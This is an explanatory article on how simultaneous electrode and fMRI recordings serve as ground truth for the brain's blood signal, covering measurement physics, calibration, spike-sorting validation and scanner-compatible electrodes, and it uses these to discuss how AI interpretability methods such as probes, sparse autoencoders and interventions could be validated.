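# Paired electrode and fMRI recordings as a model of ground truth for AI interpretability

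## What electrodes, fMRI and interpretability methods each measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps brain activity from outside the skull by tracking changes in the blood. It does not measure nerve cell activity directly, so neuroscientists have had to find out separately what the blood signal corresponds to. One way is to compare it with electrophysiology, which here means recording the electrical activity of nerve cells with electrodes placed in or on the brain. In a paired measurement, neuroscientists record from the same tissue with both methods at the same time and use the electrode recording as the reference for the fMRI signal.

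Researchers in AI interpretability face what looks like a similar problem. They study neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and try to establish what the numbers inside correspond to. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of numbers in a language model that appears whenever the text mentions Dallas, and proposes that the pattern stands for the city's name. The pattern might instead correspond to Texas or to American football, and a list of the texts that produced it would not always show which.

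Paired recording might help here in two ways. Researchers could check the model against brain recordings, by having people read the same sentences in a scanner or with electrodes in place and comparing the brain's response to "Dallas" with the model's pattern. Or they could use the same paired design without brain recordings, and compare the interpretability method with another source of knowledge about the same network, such as a mechanism for handling city names that an engineer deliberately built into it. That other source can serve as ground truth only if researchers know its value independently of the method being tested. Showing that one approach works wouldn't settle whether the other does, and both depend on what each instrument records.

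### What an electrode picks up

Neurons receive signals from one another at junctions called synapses, where an incoming signal makes charged atoms flow through the receiving neuron's membrane. If the voltage across the membrane passes a threshold, the neuron produces an action potential, or spike, a pulse of under two milliseconds that travels along its output fibre to other neurons. Logothetis and Wandell (2004), in *Interpreting the BOLD Signal*, describe the spike as the only way neurons communicate over a distance.

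Most electrodes sit in the fluid outside the cells. Current that enters a neuron at one place has to leave it at another, and the loop closes through this fluid, whose resistance turns the current into a small voltage. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, give the simplest case, a single point source in uniform tissue:

V = I / (4πσr)

Here I is the current, σ is the conductivity of the tissue and r is the distance from the source to the electrode. The voltage halves when the distance doubles. Real neurons have inward and outward currents that partly cancel, so their combined voltage falls faster, with the inverse square of the distance. The voltages from all nearby cells add up at the electrode tip, so the raw recording is a single fluctuating voltage with many sources. Researchers then separate it into components, mostly by frequency.

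The finest measure is single-unit activity, the spikes of one identified neuron, which requires a small electrode tip very close to the cell. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, a spike measures only tens to hundreds of microvolts outside the cell, compared with tens of millivolts inside it. The same review distinguishes an action potential, which is an event in a cell, from a recorded "spike", which is usually any voltage that crosses a set threshold and that researchers then attribute to an action potential. Logothetis and Wandell report that a cell's spikes disappear into the background noise when the electrode is more than about 140 micrometres away. Large cells produce larger fields and can be detected from further away, so electrodes probably over-sample them.

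When a patient with drug-resistant epilepsy and electrodes deep in the brain reads the word "Dallas" on a screen, some neuron may fire at that word and at few others. A single-unit recording will detect that neuron only if the electrode tip is within roughly a seventh of a millimetre of it.

Multi-unit activity (MUA) is the pooled spiking of the neurons near the electrode tip. To measure it, researchers keep only the part of the voltage signal above a cut-off between 300 and 500 hertz, and do not try to assign each spike to its cell. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, puts the radius of the recorded area at 100 to 300 micrometres. A rise in MUA at the word "Dallas" would mean more firing among the cells around the tip, but would not show which of them fired.

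The slow part of the same voltage, below about 200 to 250 hertz, is the local field potential (LFP). It mostly reflects synaptic currents, which last long enough to overlap and add up, whereas spikes are so brief that those of neighbouring cells seldom coincide closely enough to do so. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, the currents of the large pyramidal cells also reinforce one another because the cells stand side by side with their long branches parallel. Other slow processes contribute too, such as the voltage changes that follow a spike. On the whole, the LFP reflects the input to a patch of tissue and the processing within it, while MUA reflects the spikes the patch produces. Signals set off by "Dallas" could therefore reach a region and change its LFP while hardly changing its firing.

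Researchers disagree about how far an LFP reaches. Logothetis gives 0.5 to 3 millimetres. *Local origin of field potentials in visual cortex* (2009) reports that more than 95 per cent of the signal comes from within 250 micrometres of the electrode. Mineault, Zanos and Pack (2013), in *Local field potentials reflect multiple spatial scales in V4*, note that published estimates run from a few hundred micrometres to several millimetres. Herreras (2016), in *Local Field Potentials*, objects to the word "local". Depending on how the active cells are positioned relative to one another, their currents may cancel almost completely close by or add up to a field that spreads a long way, and a recording from one point cannot separate the near sources from the far ones. A few millimetres is therefore a sensible upper estimate for many recordings, but it is not a fixed property of the electrode.

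### From neural activity to the value of a voxel

An fMRI scanner uses a strong magnet to line up hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water. A radio pulse knocks them out of line, and the scanner records the signal they give off as it fades. Small irregularities in the magnetic field make the signal fade faster. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, disturbs the field when it has given up its oxygen but hardly at all while still carrying it. More deoxygenated blood therefore makes the signal fade faster and the image darker. Most fMRI studies use this blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD signal.

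Active tissue usually brightens in fMRI images because increased blood flow more than makes up for the oxygen it uses, which would otherwise darken it. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, give typical sizes for these changes. Oxygen consumption rises by 10 to 15 per cent and local blood flow by 30 to 50 per cent. The fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the BOLD signal rises by about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of its baseline. Blood volume in the tissue also grows by about a tenth, and returns to normal more slowly than blood flow does.

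Neurovascular coupling is the process by which neural activity changes local blood flow and volume. Kosten, Emmi and colleagues (2022), in *Combining magnetic resonance imaging with readout and/or perturbation of neural activity*, call fMRI an indirect measure for this reason, and add that researchers are still far from understanding the coupling. Moreno, Jego and colleagues (2013), in *Neurophysiological, metabolic and cellular compartments that drive neurovascular coupling and neuroimaging signals*, describe two accounts of it. In the older account, by-products of energy use, such as adenosine and lactate, widen the vessels, so blood flow depends on how much energy the tissue has used. In the newer account, the release of glutamate, the main chemical by which neurons excite one another, causes neurons and neighbouring support cells called astrocytes to give off substances that widen the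 vessels directly, so blood flow depends on signalling between cells. Both mechanisms may operate at once, and their biochemical pathways overlap, but in either case several steps separate neural activity from what the scanner measures.

Because those steps take time, the blood response to a brief burst of neural activity is delayed and smoothed. This response is called the haemodynamic response function. If the word "Dallas" appears briefly on the screen, the neural response ends within a few hundred milliseconds. According to Logothetis and Wandell, the BOLD response begins about two seconds after the stimulus and levels off at six to nine seconds. Koc and colleagues put the peak at four to six seconds and the return to baseline at twelve to twenty, with a dip below baseline that can last longer. The curve differs between people and between parts of the same brain, which explains some of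 the variation in these figures.

As a first approximation, analysts treat the response as linear: each moment of neural activity sets off its own copy of the curve, and the copies add. In symbols,

B(t) = ∫ h(τ) N(t − τ) dτ

where N is the neural activity, h the haemodynamic response function, τ the time elapsed since the activity and B the predicted BOLD signal. If "Austin" follows "Dallas" on the screen after one second, the two responses run into each other almost entirely, although an electrode would register the two bursts of activity a second apart.

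At each time point, the scanner gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue that is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. According to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*, a voxel contains a million or so brain cells. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the value for a typical voxel of 27 cubic millimetres (three millimetres on a side) as the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. That voxel has more than two hundred times the volume enclosed by the larger of Logothetis's two radii for MUA, which is only about a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Scans of small animals are finer, with a resolution of 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres, compared with two to three in people, according to Moreno and colleagues.

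The coloured patches on a published brain map are a further step removed. For each voxel separately, the analyst fits the equation

Y = Xβ + ε

in which Y is the voxel's signal over the whole session, X holds the responses that the analyst expects from the timing of the words and the haemodynamic response function, β is a set of weights, and ε is what the model leaves over. A voxel with a reliably larger weight for "Dallas" than for some comparison word would show up in colour. The result is a statistical statement about blood in a block of tissue, conditional on the response curve that the analyst assumed.

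### Activations, features and three ways to study them

A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. These computed numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers who have the model on their own machines can read every activation, whereas an fMRI scanner gives them an average over each voxel.

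Knowing the value of an activation does not show what it corresponds to. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes one proposed reason, called superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is seldom active and the concepts share the available dimensions. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that researchers propose stand for something. If **a** is the list of activations at one layer and **v** is the direction proposed for Dallas, the strength of the feature on a given text is **v** · **a**, a weighted sum of the activations.

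Keller and Eisenmann describe a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation is that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then activates one for Austin. Three kinds of method provide evidence about whether the first feature is correctly labeled "Dallas."

A *probe* is a classifier trained on activations. The researcher collects the activations for many sentences, labels each sentence by whether it mentions Dallas, for example, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Keller and Eisenmann consider this essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an fMRI technique in which a classifier uses the values of many voxels at once. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information in a form the classifier can extract, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

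The *sparse autoencoder* needs no such labels in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock:

**a** ≈ f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₙ**dₙ**

The **d**s are the directions, and n is usually larger than the number of activations in the layer. For any one text, nearly all the strengths f are zero. A person or another model examines the texts on which a direction is active and gives it a name, such as "Dallas". *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that this interpretation assumes the autoencoder has recovered the network's own features and not an arbitrary rotation of them.

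In an *intervention*, the researcher sets an internal value and observes what changes. They can set the Dallas feature to zero, raise it (steering), or replace its value with the one from a run in which the prompt named Miami (a form of activation patching), and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Tallahassee. This is the only one of the three methods that acts on the computation, but the result holds for the particular change and prompts tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the network was not using before the intervention.

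## What makes a paired measurement a ground truth

Neuroscientists also use paired recordings to check methods other than fMRI. In the simplest case, they record one neuron simultaneously with a glass pipette pressed against the cell and an electrode probe in the tissue beside it. The pipette shows when that neuron fires. The probe picks up many neurons at once, so software has to work out which spikes came from which cell, a task known as spike sorting. For the neuron under the pipette, researchers can check the software's results against the pipette recording.

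### One neuron, two electrodes

Getting both instruments to the same cell is difficult because researchers have to steer them through the brain without seeing them. For *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* (2016), Neto, Lopes and colleagues fixed the pipette and the silicon probe to two motorised arms and aligned the arms' axes. When both arms moved to the same coordinates, the tips still ended up 76 micrometres apart on average, but a software correction reduced this to about 10. The team then lowered the probe, which had 32 or 128 recording sites, into the cortex of an anaesthetised rat and advanced the pipette towards it until the pipette's tip met a firing neuron. Eleven rats yielded 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe.

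In one of these recordings, the neuron's spikes measured about 4 millivolts on the pipette but were small on the probe, 51 micrometres away. To find them, the team cut out four milliseconds of probe signal around each pipette spike and averaged the pieces. Other cells mostly fire at unrelated times, so their activity averages out, leaving the neuron's own waveform at every recording site.

The size of that waveform fell steeply with distance from the probe. Only neurons within 50 micrometres gave large signals. Between 50 and 150 micrometres, the signals ranged from 38 microvolts down to 5. Beyond 150 micrometres, even averaging produced no recognisable spike.

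The team also ran a widely used spike-detection program on the probe signal. In an easy case, the neuron fired 348 times and the program registered 386 spikes at those moments. It apparently found all of the neuron's spikes, plus some that other cells happened to fire at the same time. In a hard case, the neuron fired 150 times and the program registered only 35 spikes, some of which were probably coincidences too. A lower detection threshold would have caught more of the neuron's spikes but also more from other cells. Without the pipette, the team could not have known from the probe signal that the program had missed at least 115 spikes.

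### Five conditions

A pairing like this can serve as ground truth to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Both instruments sample the same thing.
- They do so at the same time.
- Their errors are independent.
- The reference is closer than the other instrument to the quantity of interest.
- The calibration holds in conditions other than those in which researchers fitted it.

Two instruments can be close together and still record different activity. One neuron was 160 micrometres from Neto and colleagues' probe, in the same patch of cortex, but its spikes were not in the probe's signal, so no program could have found them. This happens often. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* describes a similar rat dataset, recorded with a denser probe, in which only 21 of 43 neurons left a clear waveform. Pairing an electrode with fMRI makes the mismatch worse, because a typical human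 voxel is far larger than the volume from which an electrode picks up spikes.

Recording at the same time matters because the brain doesn't respond identically twice. Researchers who record in separate sessions can compare the average responses to a stimulus, but not how the responses vary from trial to trial. Researchers have tried both approaches with functional ultrasound, which, like fMRI, tracks blood rather than neurons. According to *Functional ultrasound imaging and neuronal activity*, several groups made separate ultrasound and electrode recordings and found that the two correlated by region, but could not explore the link in any depth. Nunez-Elizalde, Krumin and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of blood flow measured by ultrasound*, recorded both at once in awake mice and could compare them trial by trial, much as the 2001 monkey experiment had done with electrodes and fMRI.

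Two instruments' errors are not independent if one instrument's signal leaks into the other. For some neurons far from the probe, Neto and colleagues saw a deflection of up to 5 microvolts at the exact moment of the pipette spike, similar on every channel. It probably came from cross-talk between the two sets of electronics. Mistaking it for a real waveform would have made the probe seem able to detect neurons at almost any distance, so the team treated signals under 5 microvolts as possible artefacts. Light can cause similar interference in calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons carrying a protein that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does during a spike. *Combining Flexible Electrode Recordings with Two-Photon Imaging* reports that the imaging light disturbed the electrodes by about 5 microvolts, which the researchers considered negligible.

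Two methods can also share errors because they use the same data. *DeepCINAC* describes a test in which three experts watched calcium movies and marked when each cell seemed active. Pipette recordings of the same cells showed that the experts had found 87, 79 and 81 per cent of the true events. Software trained on such labels and then tested on more of them could miss the same faint events as the experts and still score well.

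Whether the reference is closer to the quantity of interest depends on the question. An electrode inside a neuron is hard to improve on for measuring that cell's firing, and *Spike Sorting by Joint Probabilistic Modeling of Neural Spike Trains and Waveforms* describes it as giving the firing times "with near certainty". But one cell's spikes would be a poor reference for the total synaptic input to a patch of cortex, and the local field potential would be a better one. A study that uses electrodes to check fMRI therefore has to specify which kind of neural activity is of interest.

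Researchers can test the last condition, that the calibration carries over, only if they also have paired recordings from the new setting, and sometimes they can't get them. *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons* concerns cells so deep in the brain that pairing a pipette with imaging in the living animal was not feasible. The team calibrated the signal in tissue outside the body and had to assume that it would behave similarly in the animal.

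*Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data* (Rupprecht, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested CASCADE, a program that estimates firing rates from calcium signals, on spinal neurons. *A database and deep learning toolbox for noise-optimized, generalized spike inference* (2021), which presented CASCADE, compiled paired recordings of 298 neurons in zebrafish and mice. The standard version of the program was trained mostly on recordings from cortex and on none from the spinal cord. For the test, the 2025 study made new paired recordings of 44 neurons in mouse spinal cord, with more than 70,000 spikes. The typical correlation with the recorded spikes was 0.47 for CASCADE's estimates and 0.25 for the raw brightness of the calcium signal. Retraining on spinal neurons raised the correlation by about 8 per cent for inhibitory cells and made no significant difference for excitatory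 ones.

The cortical calibration carried over fairly well, but not everywhere. In fast bursts, excitatory neurons typically fired 13.6 spikes within a second, but the standard program estimated 7.9. Retraining raised the estimate only to 9.4, probably because the indicator protein saturates. A different indicator can also change the calibration. *Spike inference from calcium imaging data acquired with GCaMP8 indicators* reports that only two of the variants it compared reliably reveal isolated spikes under realistic noise.

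### Correlation, calibration and causal proof

If a calcium signal and an electrode signal are correlated, either could still be wrong, or both could reflect something else, such as the animal's movements. A calibration adds a rule for converting one reading into the other, such as a number of spikes for a given rise in brightness. The rule can be precise and still be wrong, as when someone adjusts a thermometer to match a faulty one. For ground truth, researchers need to know the value itself. *From End to End*, a review of methods for recording single neurons, describes ground truth in spike sorting as prior knowledge of which neuron was active and when.

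A pipette can show exactly when a neuron fired, but not whether the animal's behaviour depended on it. Testing that would require silencing or stimulating the cell. *High-frequency spike inference with particle Gibbs sampling* describes a smaller-scale intervention that also provided ground truth. The researchers stimulated the output fibres of granule cells, small neurons in the cerebellum, and recorded the fluorescence that followed. Because they triggered the spikes, they knew when the spikes occurred and could attribute the change in brightness to them. The result covers only stimulated spikes, though, and a cell's natural firing may follow other patterns.

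### From activity to signal

With a good pairing, researchers can work out how the indirect signal arises from the activity. A basic model is

y(t) = (h * g(x))(t) + n(t)

Here y(t) is the reading at time t, such as the brightness of a cell or the BOLD signal of a voxel, and x is the neural activity over time. The function g gives the strength of the response that the activity at each moment sets off. It is a straight line if doubling the firing doubles the response, and a curve if the response levels off at high rates. As in the earlier equation for BOLD, h is the response curve. The asterisk stands for convolution, which again adds up overlapping copies of h, each now scaled by g(x). The last term, n(t), is everything else that affects the reading, including instrument noise, heartbeat and any activity that x leaves out.

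The usual linear approximation for BOLD sets g(x) = x. Calcium imaging fits the model less well because the indicator saturates after calcium has built up in the cell, so the nonlinearity comes after the smoothing rather than before it.

Researchers who record both x and y can estimate h directly. Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues found that the best filter for predicting the ultrasound signal from firing rate was about three seconds wide and did not vary between mice. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the calcium response to an average spike faded with a time constant of 0.8 seconds in cortex, but 3.1 seconds in excitatory spinal neurons and 4.4 seconds in inhibitory ones.

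Researchers often summarise the fit with the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in one signal that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for:

r² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (total variance)

The choice of h can change this figure a great deal. *Longitudinal changes in electrophysiology and widefield calcium imaging following electrode implantation* reports an average correlation of 0.35 between multi-unit activity and calcium brightness in awake mice. Convolving the spikes from the same recordings with a curve that approximates the indicator's slow response raised the average to 0.67. In terms of r², the variance explained rose from about 12 to 45 per cent.

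Noise lowers the correlation as well. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects the quantity being measured. If the noise in the two instruments is independent, it doesn't change how much their signals vary together, but it makes each signal vary more on its own. Since r divides the shared variation by the individual variation, it shrinks:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂)

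where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between firing and blood flow is 0.9, the electrode has a reliability of 0.8 and the scanner 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √0.4 ≈ 0.57, and r² is 32 per cent. Someone might conclude that two thirds of the blood signal has nothing to do with firing. In fact the true r² is 81 per cent, and noise accounts for most of the gap. Even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of only 0.63.

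If the instruments share their noise, the observed correlation can instead be too high. With the same reliabilities as before, identical noise in both instruments would produce a correlation of √(0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32 even if there were no real link. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 could therefore come from a strong link under independent noise or, at the lower end, from an artefact. To tell which, researchers have to estimate the reliabilities separately, usually by repeating the same measurement, and check for cross-talk.

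### Forward and reverse inference

A forward inference predicts the signal from the activity, and a reverse inference works back from the signal to the activity. A model can do the first well and still leave the second undecided. Imagine a voxel with two populations of neurons, A and B, that fire at rates a and b, in spikes per second. Ignore noise and delay, and let each spike in A count for three times as much as one in B:

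signal (%) = 0.03a + 0.01b

| Firing of A | Firing of B | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.70% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.70% |
| 0 | 70 | 0.70% |
| 10 | 55 | 0.85% |

The forward inference gives one answer for each row. But a reading of 0.70 per cent fits the top three rows equally well, along with every other combination for which 3a + b = 70. Moving from the top row to the bottom one, the signal rises although the firing of A has halved. In terms of probability,

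P(activity | signal) ∝ P(signal | activity) × P(activity)

The top three rows predict the same signal, so the reading doesn't change their relative probabilities. Any preference a researcher has among them must come from other knowledge.

A good calibration can hide this problem. Suppose that B always fires at half the rate of A during the paired recordings. The signal is exactly 0.035a, the correlation with A is perfect, and a researcher could reasonably adopt the rule a = signal / 0.035. Later, in a different task, A fires at 10 spikes per second and B at 40. The signal is 0.70 per cent, so the rule gives 20 spikes per second for A, twice the true rate. An electrode recording only B would fix this, because a signal of 0.70 per cent with b = 40 implies a = 10. But it would have to record during the new task, and most fMRI studies in people have no electrodes.

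Calcium imaging shows a related failure in real data. When Rupprecht and colleagues fitted a separate response curve to each inhibitory spinal neuron, their forward model predicted the neuron's brightness reasonably well. Inferring firing rates from brightness without those individual curves was much harder. For pairs of inhibitory neurons, the difference in firing rate that CASCADE inferred had a correlation of −0.12 with the true difference, compared with 0.46 for excitatory spinal neurons and 0.66 for a set of 80 cortical neurons from *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal* (Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021). Rupprecht and colleagues attribute this to differences in how cells handle calcium, which mean that the same brightness can correspond to different firing rates. The retrained program picked the busier of two five-second stretches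 83 per cent of the time when both came from the same inhibitory neuron, and 63 per cent of the time when they came from different inhibitory neurons (guessing would give 50 per cent).

### Scoring software on the known neuron

Spike sorting has gone furthest in turning paired recordings into a routine test. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, ran ten sorting programs on 650 recordings. For each known neuron they took the program's best-matching output and counted the correct spikes, the missed ones and the false ones. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times and a program assigns it 90 spikes, 80 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of true spikes it found, is 80 per cent, and its precision, the share of its spikes that are true, is 89 per cent. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error:

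accuracy = correct / (correct + missed + false) = 80 / (80 + 20 + 10) ≈ 73%

No program was best across all the recordings. Some did well with few electrodes, others with weak signals or with probes that drift through the tissue. The ranking also depends partly on chance, because paired recordings are scarce. One set had 15 known neurons, and 11 of them had a signal strong enough for any program to sort. A single mistake, such as splitting one neuron into two, could change the average accuracy by 0.05 and change which program ranked first.

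The pipette also leaves most of the recording unchecked, because it gives the correct answer for only one cell. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* (Yger, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018) notes this limit, having tested its own software this way. A program could report dozens of neurons that don't exist without lowering its score, as long as it sorted that one cell correctly.

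To get around this, researchers simulate whole recordings, in which they know every spike of every neuron, or add artificial spikes to a real recording. Most of the roughly 35,000 known neurons in Magland and colleagues' collection are simulated. The answers are exact, but the simulation may not resemble a brain closely enough. On real paired recordings, most programs had much lower precision than recall, so they reported more false spikes than they missed real ones. On simulated recordings, recall was often lower than precision. Magland and colleagues suspect that even sophisticated simulations don't yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue.

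## How one electrode array and a scanner record the same tissue

Pairing an electrode with fMRI is harder than pairing it with a pipette because the scanner has a powerful magnet and emits radio pulses. The electrode array normally records only voltages, which thin leads carry out of the brain, and it cannot detect oxygen or blood flow. The scanner measures the blood signal, usually with a coil outside the head, and researchers line up the two recordings by their timing.

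In *Simultaneous fMRI and electrophysiology*, Katz, Chao and colleagues (2018) made both recordings in a scanner with a magnetic field of 9.4 tesla (T). Most hospital scanners use 1.5 or 3 T. The researchers implanted a 16-channel electrode array, built on a flexible plastic called polyimide, in the part of a rat's cortex that responds to touch. They stimulated the forepaw electrically for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's rest in between. The scanner took an image every second while the array recorded continuously.

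### Voltages from the switching gradients

To work out where in the brain a signal comes from, the scanner adds weaker magnetic fields, called gradients, whose strength varies from one side of the head to the other. It switches them rapidly while forming an image. A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in any conducting loop, and an electrode, its lead and the return path through the tissue form one. The size of the voltage is

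V = A × dB/dt

where A is the area of the loop and dB/dt is the rate at which the field through it changes. If the loop encloses one square centimetre and the field changes by 10 teslas per second, the induced voltage is 1 millivolt, ten times the size of a 100-microvolt spike.

An amplifier with too narrow an input range saturates under such voltages. Its output sticks at the maximum, and no later processing can recover the spikes. Katz and colleagues prevented this by grounding their preamplifier to the magnet. *Brain-wide functional connectivity of face patch neurons during rest* (Zaldivar, Koyano and colleagues, 2022) recorded from monkeys at 4.7 T with an amplifier that accepted up to 500 millivolts in either direction and resolved steps of 250 nanovolts. The artefact fitted within that range, and a 100-microvolt spike still covered 400 steps. *Neuronal basis of high frequency fMRI fluctuation*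 used a cable about 45 centimetres long to move the first amplifier stage outside the gradient and radio coils.

Researchers still have to remove the interference from the recording. Logothetis's group cancelled it electronically in its 2001 monkey experiment. As Kosten and colleagues explain, an animal's body couples electrically to nearby metal even without touching it, so some of the interference current flows through the electrode. A sensor in the electrode holder measured this current, and three small coils near the electrode, at right angles to one another, measured the changing magnetic field. A circuit used both measurements to compensate for the interference.

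Greenhorn, Coizet and colleagues (2024), in *Ultrathin, flexible and MRI-compatible microelectrode array for chronic single units recording*, removed the gradient artefact after recording. The scanner repeats the same gradient pattern, so the artefact keeps the same shape and researchers can subtract it. In gel at 4.7 T, the team sent 100-microvolt pulses through one channel of their array and recovered them on other channels, even during the strongest artefacts. Gel doesn't move, but if an animal's movement shifts a lead, the loop changes shape and so does the artefact.

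Zaldivar and colleagues avoided most of the interference by leaving gaps between images. Their scanner formed each image at the start of a two-second cycle, then left 1.2 seconds free of gradient switching. They analysed only the spikes from these gaps, after a statistical clean-up of the remaining interference. The usable recordings therefore covered 60 per cent of the scan. This loss was tolerable because blood responds slowly, but the team had to assume that firing during the gaps was representative of the rest of the scan.

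### Heat from the radio pulses

The scanner's radio pulses also deposit energy in tissue. A metal lead can act as an antenna, and the current it picks up heats the tissue around the electrode. The usual safety measure is the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram:

SAR = σE² / ρ

Here σ is the tissue's electrical conductivity, E the strength of the electric field and ρ the tissue's density. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises at a rate equal to SAR divided by the specific heat capacity.

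Greenhorn and colleagues measured this with optical thermometers in gel, during a scan of 504 seconds chosen for its high radio power. At the position of the array's tip, the SAR was 1.90 watts per kilogram without the implant and 2.38 with it. Using the heat capacity of water, the second figure implies a rise of

2.38 × 504 / 4184 ≈ 0.29 °C

of which the implant accounts for about 0.06 °C. At the connector, where the wires are thicker, the SAR rose from 2.97 to 5.29, which implies a rise of 0.64 °C. Both are well below the 2 °C that the team gives as the accepted limit for the brain.

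The main remedy is to use less metal. In *Accelerated Electromagnetic Simulation of MRI RF Interactions with Graphene Microtransistor-Based Neural Probes*, Kumar, Labastida-Ramírez and colleagues (2026) simulated arrays that detect voltage with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick whose conductivity changes with the electrical activity around it. They used a radio frequency of 300 megahertz, which corresponds to a field of about 7 T. In a model rat, the highest SAR averaged over 0.1 grams of tissue was 4.3 watts per kilogram without an array, 5.3 with one inside the cortex and 5.5 with one on its surface. The human limit for local heating is 10 watts per kilogram, and there is no standard limit for rodents.

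The peak electric field rose much more, from 350 to 6,970 volts per metre with the array inside the cortex. This field is presumably confined to a tiny volume beside the probe, so averaging over 0.1 grams dilutes it. Heat also spreads quickly over such short distances, which makes the average a reasonable guide. A temperature measurement at a real probe would be better evidence. Kumar and colleagues add that radio-frequency exposure has been linked to changes in how readily neurons fire, so it could alter the activity the electrodes measure.

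Researchers can also choose gentler scans for patients. *A study of the electro-haemodynamic coupling using simultaneously acquired intracranial EEG* used fMRI at 1.5 T to scan six people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The scans kept the average specific absorption rate (SAR) in the head below 0.1 watts per kilogram, against a limit of 3.2, and the transmitting coil covered only the head. Fujita, Khoo and colleagues (2022) examined the same combination at 3 T in *Evaluating the Safety of Simultaneous Intracranial Electroencephalography and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, because equipment that is safe on its own may not be safe when combined.

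### Lost images and injured tissue around the electrode

Magnetic susceptibility is the degree to which a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field. If an electrode's susceptibility differs from that of tissue, it distorts the field around it. For a long wire at right angles to the scanner's field, the largest distortion at a distance r from the wire's centre is

ΔB = ½ Δχ B₀ (a/r)²

where Δχ is the difference in susceptibility, B₀ the scanner's field and a the wire's radius. A stronger magnet therefore makes the distortion worse, and so does a thicker wire.

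The distortion darkens the image just as deoxygenated blood does, so a scan sensitive to BOLD is usually sensitive to metal too. In *MRI-compatible soft fiber bioelectronics for multimodal assessment of electrical neural stimulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on images of rat brains at 11.7 T. A platinum-iridium wire 80 micrometres thick left a dark area 1 millimetre across on an anatomical scan. On the fast type of scan used for fMRI, the dark area was 2.7 millimetres across, more than thirty times the wire's width.

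The tissue nearest the electrode can therefore be the worst imaged. Such a wire could detect spikes only from neurons within about 0.14 millimetres, well inside the dark area. Researchers would have to compare spikes from tissue they could not image with the BOLD signal from voxels further out.

Better-matched materials largely solve this. Li and colleagues made their electrode from PEDOT:PSS, a conducting polymer, processed so that its susceptibility was −9.23 parts per million, compared with −9.05 for brain tissue. By the formula above, the distortion at the fibre's surface would be only about 1 microtesla at 11.7 T. An 80-micrometre fibre left a dark spot about 0.3 millimetres wide on the fMRI-type scan. *A Polymer Thick Film on an Organic Substrate Grid Electrode* (Chen, Ay and colleagues, 2024) also reports reduced image artefacts, using a polymer film for a grid that lies on the brain's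 surface. Copper is another good match but is toxic to tissue, so *Sleep fMRI with simultaneous electrophysiology at 9.4 T in male mice* describes copper arrays with gold-plated recording sites.

The rest of the implant can also cause artefacts. Greenhorn and colleagues' array had a metal layer only 50 nanometres thick and was invisible in gel, even on an fMRI-type scan. But in living rats with long-term implants, the connector on the head produced such strong artefacts that the team could not see the implanted region properly and had to use a different type of scan to look for the array.

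Implantation can also injure the tissue the electrodes record from. Metal electrodes are more than ten million times stiffer than brain tissue, and the mismatch can cause inflammation, scarring and the loss of nearby neurons. The clearest spikes come from the nearest cells, so losing even a thin layer of them would affect the recording. Damage to small blood vessels could also affect the fMRI signal.

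Soft electrodes do less harm once in place, but they are hard to insert. Greenhorn and colleagues stiffened their 30-micrometre-thick array with a soluble coating of sugar or a polymer, which made it about 400 micrometres thick during insertion. After 58 days, they found slightly more astrocytes around the implant and some local disruption, but the density of neurons was mostly unaffected. Li and colleagues guided their fibre in with a tungsten wire and report damage of less than 100 micrometres. Both results are encouraging, but 100 micrometres is still a large part of the distance over which an electrode can detect spikes.

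### Which designs have recorded single neurons during a scan

A paper may call an electrode MRI-compatible because it doesn't spoil the image, because it stays cool, or because it records neurons during a scan. Only the last gives a paired measurement. Katz and colleagues measured 16 single neurons from nine recordings at the same time as BOLD, multi-unit activity and field potentials. Zaldivar and colleagues recorded 157 neurons in five monkeys, using bundles of 32 or 64 fine nickel-chromium wires. They injected an iron-oxide contrast agent to strengthen the fMRI signal, so their scans tracked blood volume instead of BOLD.

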